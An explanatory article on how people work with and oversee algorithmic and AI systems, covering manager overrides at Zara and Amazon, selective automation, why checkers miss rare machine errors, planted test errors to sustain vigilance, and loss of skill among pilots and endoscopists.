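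The managers still seemed to be following the old rule. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week the stock would last made an override 0.9 percentage points more likely. These managers also overrode the software more when they had more prices to set. Their overrides tended to merge price groups, which left them with fewer decisions the following week. Franchise managers were slightly more likely to follow the software when they had more prices to set.

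Zara tried to change the managers' habits by changing what they saw on the screen. In summer 2011, it began showing them the revenue they had earned so far as a share of the stock's full-price value, but this had no clear effect. A year later, it added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year, and franchise managers' adherence rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own stores. Managers apparently responded more to the figure when they could compare it with their own past results.

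Franchise managers who had followed the software least became about 15 points more likely to follow it, while those who had followed it most became about 5 points less likely. Part of this contrast may be regression to the mean, because people with unusually high or low figures tend to move back towards the average anyway. Zara also changed the screen for every country at once, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's. Revenue improved as managers followed the software more, but Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca didn't estimate how much each override cost.

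Other managers have been just as reluctant to change. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on stock ordering, store managers kept postponing orders that an algorithm recommended and rushed to place orders when it recommended none. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also cite a consumer electronics company whose experts were overriding new inventory software more than 80% of the time a year after its introduction. At that rate, the company was paying for software but relying mostly on its experts' judgement, and learning little about which was better.

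### Looking too dependent on the machine

Some people ignore good advice because they don't want others to see them relying on it. Almog (2025) tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* by hiring 450 US freelancers through the job platform Upwork to categorize images. The workers gave an initial answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. They earned $10, and a human-resources specialist's evaluation would help decide which 30% were invited back to repeat the task for $20.

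Almog showed the specialist only the final accuracy of one group of workers. For another group, the specialist also saw how often they had changed their answer to match the AI. Almog told all the workers that the specialist would judge them on how accurate they were likely to be if they repeated the task with the AI's help, so in theory they had no reason to hide their use of it.

Workers switched to the AI's answer on 30.5% of images when their use of the AI was private and on 26.2% when the specialist could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% when it was private to 76.4% when it was visible. Workers also spent about 10% longer on their initial answers when it was visible, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers did not get better at choosing which recommendations to accept.

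To find out what was worrying them, Almog let the workers choose which trait public feedback on their Upwork profile would highlight: effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. When the feedback would also reveal whether they used the AI more than average, the share who chose confidence more than doubled. Their worry was justified, because when Almog rehired some of the workers to rate one another, they marked people down for using the AI, even though their pay depended on picking an accurate partner. Adopting three more of its recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

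The task took half an hour, and the workers didn't know their evaluator. Almog expects the effect to be larger in ordinary jobs, where the criteria for a good evaluation are less clear. The effect didn't shrink when workers knew the specialist had been reassured about their good records on the platform, which suggests that a supervisor's trust may not remove it. A depot that shows supervisors how often each operator accepts the machine's choice could therefore cause needless overrides, even if it never asks for them. It could instead show supervisors how many parcels reached the right cage, since that is the purpose of the work.

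### Amazon's dispute over staffing

Amazon's warehouse managers have faced the opposite pressure. The company is testing software called Full Facility Load Balancing, which recommends moving workers between areas of a warehouse as package volume changes. Business Insider reported on the tests in summer 2026, using internal documents and Slack messages. The software rechecks staffing about every three minutes, according to *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), a summary of the reporting by the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. Internal documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. Amazon disputes both figures and says they came from hypothetical models.

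Some managers ignored the recommendations or asked engineers to turn the system off. newmoney's *Amazon*, a Greek account of the dispute, describes a manager who made this request shortly after a pilot began and promised to explain later. A product manager agreed within minutes to suspend enforcement.

Managers complained that the software removed staff after brief dips in volume, though the work could return minutes later. El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* reports that it also took people from critical areas and left others with nothing to do while systems synchronised. One supervisor said its decisions sent some packages around the warehouse several times before anyone processed them properly. If these complaints are accurate, the managers had information that the software lacked or used badly, like the merchants who improved decisions on new car parts.

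Another manager asked whether the software took into account that Henry, who is 1.90 metres tall and weighs 113 kilos, was much better at chasing packages than Henrietta, who is 67, short and slight. Workers do differ, and a system that treats them as interchangeable will make mistakes. But the manager relied on age and build, and records of each person's performance would be a better guide. Local knowledge can include prejudice, which is one reason managers' exceptions often turned out badly in the study by Hoffman and colleagues.

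Managers also had their own goals. Some wanted to keep extra people in their area to protect its productivity, according to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of the Business Insider report. Amazon's documents describe overstaffing, loopholes and managers who edited time records to hide hours. Keeping three spare workers may make sense for a manager whose own area has to perform well, even if another area needs them more. In Athey and colleagues' model, this misalignment strengthens the case for giving the machine the final say. Amazon could also reduce it by judging managers on the whole warehouse's results.

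Amazon told Business Insider that the report's premise was wrong. It said it was testing the software at a small number of US sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the tool gave them better information. It attributed some of the criticisms to an early planning document and said the problems were neither widespread nor continuing. It also said it would use test results and employees' feedback to refine the system before any wider rollout.

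However, the planning documents suggest a move towards less discretion. IT之家 reports that Amazon had begun to track manual changes more closely and planned stricter limits, and that enforcement was listed in one document as the ultimate goal for 2026. Amazon is also automating its longer-range staffing plans. In *Amazon Supply Chain and Logistics*, an Amazon engineer's profile on the company's website, Kamnani describes a separate planning platform that covers more than 100 North American sort centres and is moving towards "hands-off-the-wheel" planning.

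One argument in the documents is that Amazon can't properly measure the algorithm's accuracy unless it enforces the recommendations. This is partly true, because if the software recommends nine people and the manager keeps twelve, nobody learns whether nine would have been enough. Altered time records make the data worse. But if Amazon enforced every recommendation, it would no longer find out when managers know better. It could enforce recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and let managers decide on the others. Comparing results across the whole warehouse would show which arrangement worked better, and in which conditions.

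### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

Selective automation is a middle course for firms between accepting all overrides and banning them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compared ways of dividing work between people and AI in an online fact-checking experiment. An AI prediction could either settle a case automatically or go to a person as advice.

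The method used by Agarwal and colleagues doesn't depend on a theory of how people use advice. To compare policies, a firm mainly needs to know how often people reach the right answer at a given level of AI confidence. That figure already includes the effects of mistrust, overconfidence and reduced effort, so the firm doesn't have to separate those effects. Agarwal and colleagues found that the method accurately predicted how well people and AI would perform under policies whose results they hadn't used to make the predictions.

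The best policy automated the other cases and left the uncertain ones to people, who were shown the AI's prediction, although seeing it added almost nothing. People gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information and to a lesser extent because they underestimated the AI.

Dividing the cases can bring most of the gain, as a made-up example from the parcel depot shows. Suppose the software sorts 100 parcels by how confident it is about the right cage, and the depot measures how often the software and the operator are each correct.

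| Software's confidence | Parcels | Software alone | Operator alone | Operator shown the software's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 98% | 88% | 94% |
| Medium | 20 | 80% | 85% | 86% |
| Low | 10 | 55% | 80% | 80% |

If the software decides everything, about 90 parcels go to the right cage. If the operator sees the software's choice and has the final say on every parcel, 91 do. If the software handles the high-confidence parcels and the operator handles the other 30 alone, the number rises to 93.6. Showing the operator the software's choice for those 30 raises it only to 93.8. Dividing the parcels this way helps mainly because it prevents the operator from overriding the software on easy parcels, where the operator's changes cause more errors than they correct.

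This arrangement also removes some of the reasons for bad overrides. An operator who receives a torn label with no recommendation can't reject the machine's advice just to avoid looking dependent on it. The operator also sees fewer easy cases where old habits could interfere. Workers may still object to losing a say over the other 70 parcels, and their wish for control deserves weight even when granting it doesn't improve accuracy.

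The fact-checking findings may well carry over to a depot's classification tasks, such as reading a label, choosing a cage and inspecting a photograph for damage, which resemble fact-checking more closely than the rest of its work does. The car-parts experiment gives some support from a real business, since merchants helped with new products and hurt with established ones. But the depot would have to measure its own software and operators, because the right dividing line between them depends on how accurate each is.

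People doing physical work also get information that never reaches the software. If a box has a clear label but smells of solvent, the software would assign it to a cage with high confidence and wouldn't pass it to the operator, who may be the only one able to tell that something is wrong. A system that involves people only when the software's confidence is low will miss such cases, so operators need to be able to step in without being asked. Confidence can also be misleading when conditions change, for example if a supplier introduces shiny packaging that the camera misreads.

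The cost of mistakes also varies more. If the software assigns a parcel to a cage with 98% confidence and a misrouted parcel costs €5, the expected loss is 10 cents, which is probably less than the cost of asking the operator. If the parcel is a drum of solvent and a mistake could cost €5,000, the same 2% risk means an expected loss of €100, which justifies a check. The depot should therefore require higher confidence before it lets the software handle dangerous or valuable goods alone.

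Asking a person to decide also works better when the task can wait. A fact-checker can review an uncertain claim whenever convenient, and an item with a torn label can sit on the holding shelf. But if a robot arm becomes uncertain halfway through lifting a heavy crate, it can't leave the crate in the air until someone is free. The depot has to have the arm check its grip before lifting, or give it a safe way to set the crate down while it waits for the operator.

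## Why do people stop checking a machine that rarely fails?

Selective automation relies on the machine to identify its own doubtful cases. But machines also make mistakes with high confidence, so many firms ask a person to check the ordinary output as well. Suppose the parcel software sends one parcel in 1,000 to the wrong cage while an operator watches the routings on a screen. The operator may miss that parcel because people, even well-paid and conscientious ones, are bad at noticing things that rarely appear. A separate problem is that even a fully alert operator may stop trying, because checking takes effort and almost never changes where a parcel goes.

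### Rare errors are hard to see

People get worse at detecting occasional signals the longer they watch for them, an effect called the *vigilance decrement*. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, measured it in the 1940s by having people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in small steps and now and then made a double jump. They missed more of the double jumps after half an hour than at the start.

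Mackworth's signals disappeared in a moment, but an operator reviewing a routing can look for as long as the belt allows. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments and the work of radiologists and airport screeners, who can keep each image in view until they move on. They still miss rare items. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that miss rates in search experiments rise from 10% to 30–40% or more when the only change is that the target appears less often. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% made people miss four times as many targets. Caruso and colleagues explain that people can still tell a target from a harmless item about as well as before, but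 they need more evidence before reporting one.

A machine's recommendation also creates *automation bias*, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, even when that evidence is correct. People may miss a problem the machine didn't report, or follow an instruction they had reason to doubt. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, although they said in interviews that they wouldn't. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the AI suggested a wrong rating.

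Money helps people find rare targets, but its effect is limited. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports an experiment in which people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal. When reward and rarity had opposing effects, though, the effect of rarity was stronger.

### Why checking doesn't pay

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show how a worker with no bias at all can lean on a machine too much. The worker earns γ for a correct answer, loses β for a wrong one, and spends effort worth λ to work out an answer alone. If the machine is right with probability P_AI and the worker with probability P_H, the worker does best to accept the machine's answer whenever

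P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose a correct routing earns the operator 8 cents, a wrong one costs 2 cents, and working out the routing takes 2 cents' worth of effort. The last term is then 0.2, so an operator who would be right 95% of the time should accept the answer of any machine that is right at least 75% of the time.

The problem gets worse as the machine improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the *human-AI contracting paradox*. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their argument, the pay needed to keep a checker vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer. A firm may therefore rationally delay adopting a better machine, choose a less reliable one, or do without the checker, even when the checker and the machine together would produce the best results.

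Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalise the result. In their model, the machine is wrong with probability p, and the worker chooses an effort between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, effort e is also the probability that the worker corrects an error when there is one, and it costs the worker e²/2. If the firm pays R for each correct output, the worker's expected payoff is

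R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2.

Suppose the machine fails with probability p and the firm pays the worker R for catching a failure. At effort level e, a little more effort brings in an expected Rp and adds a burden of e, so the worker chooses e = Rp. To keep effort at 0.5, the firm has to set R at 0.5/p.

| Machine's error rate | Reward per correct output | Expected pay per output | Pay per error caught |
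|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 95 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 9,950 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 999,500 |

The effort costs the worker only 0.125 in every row. Nearly all the pay is for outputs the machine would have got right anyway.

Yin and colleagues also prove that no other payment formula based on accuracy avoids the problem, including those that use random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy or comparisons with other workers' answers. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to log(1/p). This minimum grows much more slowly than 1/p, since log(1/p) only triples when the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, but it still rises without limit as errors become rarer.

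The theorem assumes that pay can't fall below zero. If fines were allowed and the error rate were 0.1%, the firm could pay 0.375 per output and deduct 500 for every missed error. The worker would again choose an effort of 0.5 and just break even. But a single missed parcel would cancel the pay for over 1,300 others, so few workers would accept the contract.

The number of outputs the firm judges together also matters, and Yin and colleagues take it as given. If the depot can make the batch larger as the machine improves, it can avoid much of the cost. At an error rate of 0.1%, a bonus of 824 for 1,000 parcels without a mistake makes an effort of 0.5 the worker's best choice and costs the depot about 0.5 per parcel. But the depot has to find out whether all 1,000 were right, and a worker who makes the intended effort still loses the bonus about 39% of the time. At one error in a million, the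 batch would have to be about a million parcels, or more than six months of full-time sorting.

Workers who are slower to spot errors will stop checking first. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, the return on the first moment of checking is proportional to the machine's error rate. If the machine's success rate rises from 65% to 95%, a worker has to be seven times as good at spotting errors as was needed at 65% for any checking to be worthwhile. One operator may therefore check carefully while another with the same screen and pay doesn't check at all.

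### Planting errors on purpose

Yin and colleagues propose *sentinel tasks*, which are test cases with known answers that the firm hides in the ordinary work. In each one, the firm has the machine show a wrong output and pays the worker a bonus for correcting it. If 5% of outputs are sentinel tasks and the bonus is 10, each extra unit of effort raises the worker's expected bonus by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The worker then chooses an effort of 0.5 whether the machine is wrong once in ten times or once in a million. The firm pays an expected bonus of 0.25 per output, compared with the 499.75 it would have to pay if it rewarded accuracy at an error rate of 0.1%.

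The firm can also test less often and pay a larger bonus. Putting sentinel tasks in 1% of outputs with a bonus of 50 produces the same effort and the same expected bonus. This takes less working time, but it makes the worker's income more erratic and gives the firm fewer results for judging performance.

Sentinel tasks keep the cost of attention from rising, but attention still becomes less valuable as real errors become rarer. In this example, the firm spends about 5 on bonuses for each real error caught when the machine is wrong 10% of the time, 53 when it is wrong 1% of the time, and 526 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. The firm also has to create the sentinel tasks.

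Yin and colleagues tested their scheme and found that it cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. The tests used simulated workers whose effort followed the model's assumptions, so the savings are weak evidence of how real people would respond.

Experiments with people suggest that planting targets also helps them find the ordinary ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search for a T or an O among similar-looking letters. When they scattered planted targets through the task and told students afterwards where each one was, detection on the ordinary trials rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. The students received course credit but no bonus for finding a target. The improvement seems to have come from attention.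 Targets seemed more common to the students, and eye tracking showed that they looked first at letters resembling the ones planted most often.

If a machine makes errors in 0.1% of its outputs and a depot plants errors in 5%, the operator would see about 50 planted errors for every real one. Wrong routings would no longer be rare, which should improve the operator's attention as well as the incentive to check. There is some risk that operators would start to see errors where there are none and override the machine needlessly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments that tested seven remedies for missed targets. Only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and it also raised false alarms.

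### What airports have learned

Airports have used planted tests for years. Their system, *threat image projection*, adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at one European airport found 88% of the planted items. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. The threat of retraining, like the bonus Yin and colleagues propose, gives workers a reason to look that doesn't depend on how often real threats appear.

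Workers may learn to recognise the tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images, and the screeners judged 34% of them to be wrongly drawn or implausible. Some weapons appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe, and some guns lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put one. They judged 65% of the images to be flawed when the system had added the threat to loose items in a tray, but only 8% when the threat was in a bag. A screener who looks for drawing errors can get a high score and still miss a bomb. The researchers conclude that the system still serves its purpose, because about two-thirds of the images look realistic.

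Yin and colleagues suggest building some tests from the machine's own past mistakes. The depot could reuse labels that the software misread last month, along with the wrong cage numbers it proposed. An operator can recognise such a test only by checking the routing, which is what the depot wants them to do. Real mistakes are limited, however, and are scarcest when the machine is very good, so a depot may have to add invented ones.

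The tests also have to cover every kind of error that matters. When Becker and colleagues planted only one of the two target letters in their experiment, students got no better at finding the other. A depot that plants only misread postcodes may therefore not help its checkers spot leaking boxes. Another option is to have two people check each item independently, though this means paying a second checker. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted tests gave no better detection than this double screening.

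### When a planted fault could hurt someone

The fake bomb an airport plants to test its screeners exists only on a screen. In physical work, a realistic fault could be dangerous. Nobody should make a robot arm loosen its grip on a crate to see whether the operator is watching. A depot can instead show the operator a wrong proposal without letting the robot act on it. The screen shows the wrong cage, but the software keeps the right one in memory and the arm uses it whether or not the operator objects. For faults in movement, such as a slipping grip, the depot can use recorded video or a simulator away from the live robot cell.

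Operators can react dangerously to a harmless test image. An operator who responds to a planted fault by hitting the emergency stop may leave a heavy load hanging, and one who has seen 50 tests may assume that the next alarm is also a test. Tests are therefore safer for decisions that can wait a few seconds than for hazards that require an instant response.

Workers also have to accept the tests. In Yin and colleagues' model, workers know how often sentinel tasks occur and what each one pays, but not which tasks they are. A depot can be equally open without weakening the incentive. If operators learn by accident that managers have been sending them false routings, they may reasonably distrust both the managers and the machine. Yin and colleagues call for fair wages, transparent policies and respect for workers' autonomy. Paying bonuses on top of an adequate wage would also help, because a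 bonus that replaces part of the wage in effect penalizes normal lapses.

### The scaling paradox

Workers who overrate a machine check it even less than their incentives justify. Qi and Wang found that when this happens, a better machine can lower the combined output of worker and machine, even below what the worker would produce alone. They call this the *scaling paradox*, because AI developers usually improve their systems by making them larger.

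Suppose a clerk handles damage claims for the depot. Each claim takes an hour to set up, an AI system then drafts a decision, and the clerk spends t hours checking it. If the system succeeds with probability a, the clerk corrects a bad draft with probability 1 − exp(−t). In 100 hours, the number of claims settled correctly is

[1 − (1 − a)exp(−t)] × 100/(1 + t).

With more checking, a larger share of claims are right, but there is time for fewer claims. Qi and Wang's workers know how large the system is but may misjudge how much its size helps with their own work. The last column of the table is for a clerk who overestimates this effect by a factor of 3.1.

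| System's true success rate | What the overrating clerk believes | Correct claims, accurate belief | Correct claims, overrated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 10% | 28% | 33.4 | 32.1 |
| 20% | 50% | 35.6 | 20.0 |
| 30% | 67% | 38.5 | 30.0 |
| 50% | 88% | 50.0 | 50.0 |

When the AI's true success rate rises from 10% to 20%, the clerk who overrates it stops checking altogether, rushes through 100 claims and gets 80 wrong. A clerk with accurate beliefs would have spent about 50 minutes checking each one. The overconfident clerk's output doesn't return to its level without AI until the system succeeds about 32% of the time.

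At a success rate of 50%, even the clerk with accurate beliefs stops checking, because an hour spent starting a new claim produces more than an hour spent correcting an old one. In this model, checking stops being worthwhile when the success rate reaches t₀/(1 + t₀), where t₀ is the set-up time. The threshold is so low because failure in the model does no harm beyond the wasted time. If each wrong claim cost the depot half as much as a correct one earned, unchecked work at 50% would be worth 25 instead of 50, and spending about 40 minutes checking each claim would raise that to 37.

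Experience may not correct the misjudgement. Qi and Wang point out that people often learn whether a machine was right only when they follow it, that its performance varies between tasks, and that new versions arrive before anyone knows the old one well. They recommend that firms tell workers how well the system performs, which helps most when workers overrate it. They also consider charging workers part of the cost of each use, so that they take on fewer projects and check each one more carefully, but workers stop using the system if the charge is too high.

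A firm that pays for each use of AI wants workers to check more than they choose to, even when the workers' beliefs are accurate. Mild scepticism can therefore bring workers' effort closer to what the firm wants. Rewarding employees for heavy AI use, a practice Qi and Wang criticise, has the opposite effect.

### Paying for independent judgement

Instead of planting errors, a firm can pay people extra to work out the answer themselves. Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with an AI's advice. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 pence if they had solved the image without accepting the AI's answer. A third earned 3 pence, plus another 6 pence if they had solved the image themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

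| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The bonus on every image was easy to game. People offered it often chose to solve an image themselves and then entered the answer the AI had just given them. They gave the AI's answer on 45% of the images they claimed to solve independently, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. Some of these matches were honest agreement, but several participants admitted to copying the AI for the money.

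The targeted bonus worked better on images that humans usually classify more accurately than the AI, where it raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%. But overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point, and people found the task more demanding and completed fewer images. Multiplying accuracy by the number completed gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 without any bonus. The targeted bonus is therefore better suited to work where a mistake does more harm than a delay, such as routing dangerous goods, than to work on a fast conveyor belt.

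### Machines with predictable weak spots

Paying people to check costs much less when they know where to look. Suppose the parcel software is wrong on 1% of parcels, and all of its errors are on the 10% of parcels with torn labels, where it is wrong 10% of the time. If the depot pays for accuracy on every parcel, an effort of 0.5 costs 4,975 per 100 parcels. If it pays only for accuracy on the ten with torn labels, the same effort on those parcels costs 47.5 and catches as many errors. This is why the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative advises firms to prefer machines that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others over machines that are equally reliable at everything.

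Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares an unevenly reliable AI system to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans, which are dangerous, make up 80% of the distance. Doubling the number of supports halves every span but leaves that proportion unchanged, so a better average score doesn't eliminate surprising failures. A person who could see the supports would use only the short spans. Gans also shows that people can need long experience with a system to learn where it is reliable, especially when their tasks vary widely. A depot would do better to measure error rates by label condition, parcel type and supplier and share the results with operators than to leave them to find the pattern themselves.

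### Dropping the check

Sometimes the best choice is to stop asking people to check. In the sentinel example, the firm spends between 5 and 526 on bonuses for each real error caught, depending on the machine's error rate. If a misrouted parcel costs the depot 50 in the same units, the check is clearly worthwhile at an error rate of 10%, roughly breaks even at 1%, and loses money at 0.1%. At that lowest rate, the depot should accept the software's routings and move the operator to work where a person makes more difference. It still needs to inspect a small random sample to notice if the error rate rises.

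Many firms formally require the check but pay nothing extra for vigilance. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative warns that this can create an illusion of control. The firm pays someone to approve routings, catches few errors, and has a person to blame for those that get through. It may also leave out other safeguards, such as a second scanner at the cage, because it believes the operator is already checking. If a single missed error could injure someone, dropping the check without such a safeguard would be reckless, and the firm has to either pay for real attention or make the error harmless.

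## How can workers keep the skill to take over?

Even when workers at a depot no longer check ordinary routings, someone must be able to step in if the arm or the software fails outright. In a *takeover*, a person takes direct control of a task the machine was performing. This requires more skill than approving a cage number, and the person taking over has usually had little recent practice. Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits.

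### Bainbridge's argument

Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with the hardest cases and the task of watching the machine. As long as the machine works, the operator doesn't practise. When it fails, the operator may have to do things that normal operation never requires. Bainbridge concluded that a person taking over needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation tends to leave that person out of practice and facing a sudden rush of work.

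Manual skill is one of three things operators can lose, especially timing and knowing how far to move a control. Experienced operators bring a plant to a new output level smoothly and with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot in both directions. After months of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction.

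Diagnostic skill, the ability to work out what has gone wrong, depends on knowing how the process behaves. People learn this by acting and seeing the results, and they remember it better the more they use it. Bainbridge thought classroom teaching without practical exercises was a poor substitute for this experience.

Awareness is knowing what the machine is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Researchers call the resulting drop in performance the *out-of-the-loop problem*. It can affect even a highly skilled operator who has looked elsewhere for a few minutes. It passes once the operator has caught up, whereas lost skill takes practice to restore.

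If the arm in the parcel cell starts dropping boxes, the operator needs the manual skill to sort by hand at a reasonable speed. The operator also needs the diagnostic skill to work out whether the cause is a worn suction cup or a new type of glossy packaging, and has to know which parcels the arm had sorted before the trouble began.

### What pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged about 17,800 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Only two said they ever practised with all the automation off.

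The pilots' hand flying was still good. During arrival, without the autopilot or the display that shows how to steer, they went off course on one of 48 assignments, compared with none on autopilot. They missed their altitude by more than 300 feet on five of 48, compared with one on autopilot, but this difference could be due to chance.

The pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. Without the navigation computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the warnings that normally identify instrument faults, then made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot noticed something was wrong, but many didn't deal with it properly.

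| Fault | Compared other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

In the airspeed test, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

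These results can't show that automation caused the weakness. Casner and colleagues tested a few volunteers once, with no earlier scores and no comparison group, and the diagnostic tasks may have been harder. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, but mind-wandering could be a sign of weaker pilots as well as a cause of weaker skills. A 1971 experiment they cite gives better evidence on cause. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and then stopped them flying for four months. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their ability to remember procedures and keep track of the flight declined significantly. However, that experiment tested the effect of not flying at all, rather than of supervising a machine.

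Manual skill can also decline. *Flying the Needles* (2016) compared 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and use automation heavily, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. This is compatible with the 747 results, because a pilot can become less precise without making an error large enough for Casner and colleagues to count. But airlines hadn't assigned these pilots to long-haul or short-haul work at random, and the comparison can't separate the effect of automation from the effect of flying less often.

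### Doctors on the days without AI

Endoscopists examine the colon with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had installed AI to point out possible growths. Once installed, the AI was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

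The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but other things had changed besides the AI. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether the busier doctors hurried. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, no better than before it arrived. A change in patients or workload could have lowered the detection rate both with and without AI.

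*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 endoscopists before they used AI, while they used it, and after its removal. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
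| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither they nor the experienced doctors performed significantly better or worse than before they had it. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill, particularly among the less experienced. The experienced group's results are also compatible with a modest decline.

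Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using it. If so, the Polish doctors had become less attentive but had not forgotten how to look. Depot operators could still have the same problem, because they have to take over while they are used to relying on the machine, as the Polish doctors were.

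### When the expert no longer needs a second pair of hands

The pilots and endoscopists had learned their jobs before the machine took over part of them, but Matt Beane studied surgical trainees who were still learning. His *Shadow Learning* (2018) draws on a two-year comparison of robotic and traditional operations at five hospitals and interviews at 13 leading teaching hospitals. In traditional surgery, trainees learned by doing gradually more of each operation. A surgical robot lets one surgeon control the instruments from a console, leaving the trainee little to do. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that trainees got "ten to twenty times less practice". Even those who got a turn could lose it at once if the senior surgeon took back control.

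According to Beane's account in Medical Xpress (2018), very few trainees learned robotic surgery well, yet all of them were legally allowed to perform it when they finished. Those who succeeded often bent the rules. They specialised early, rehearsed away from the operating theatre and operated with less supervision than they were supposed to have.

Fieldwork like this shows well how practice disappears, but it doesn't measure how much skill the trainees lost or whether patients suffered. The robot also made no decisions. Trainees lost practice because the expert could manage without them. The same could happen in a depot where a remote specialist clears every fault before the operator has tried.

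Technology can also help beginners if they still do the work themselves. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. But the study included only six endoscopists, so individual differences could easily explain the result.

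### Who will become the next expert?

Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on former manual operators whose skills the next generation would never acquire. Firms have a financial reason to let this happen, because if they pay to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, a competitor can hire the trained worker. They have traditionally avoided this problem by giving trainees simple work that more than covers their pay. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that charges clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. If AI reviews the contracts, the trainee has no way to pay for the training.

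In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo work out when this bargain survives. They divide the output of a fully trained worker by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. If this ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below e, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI can make it collapse.

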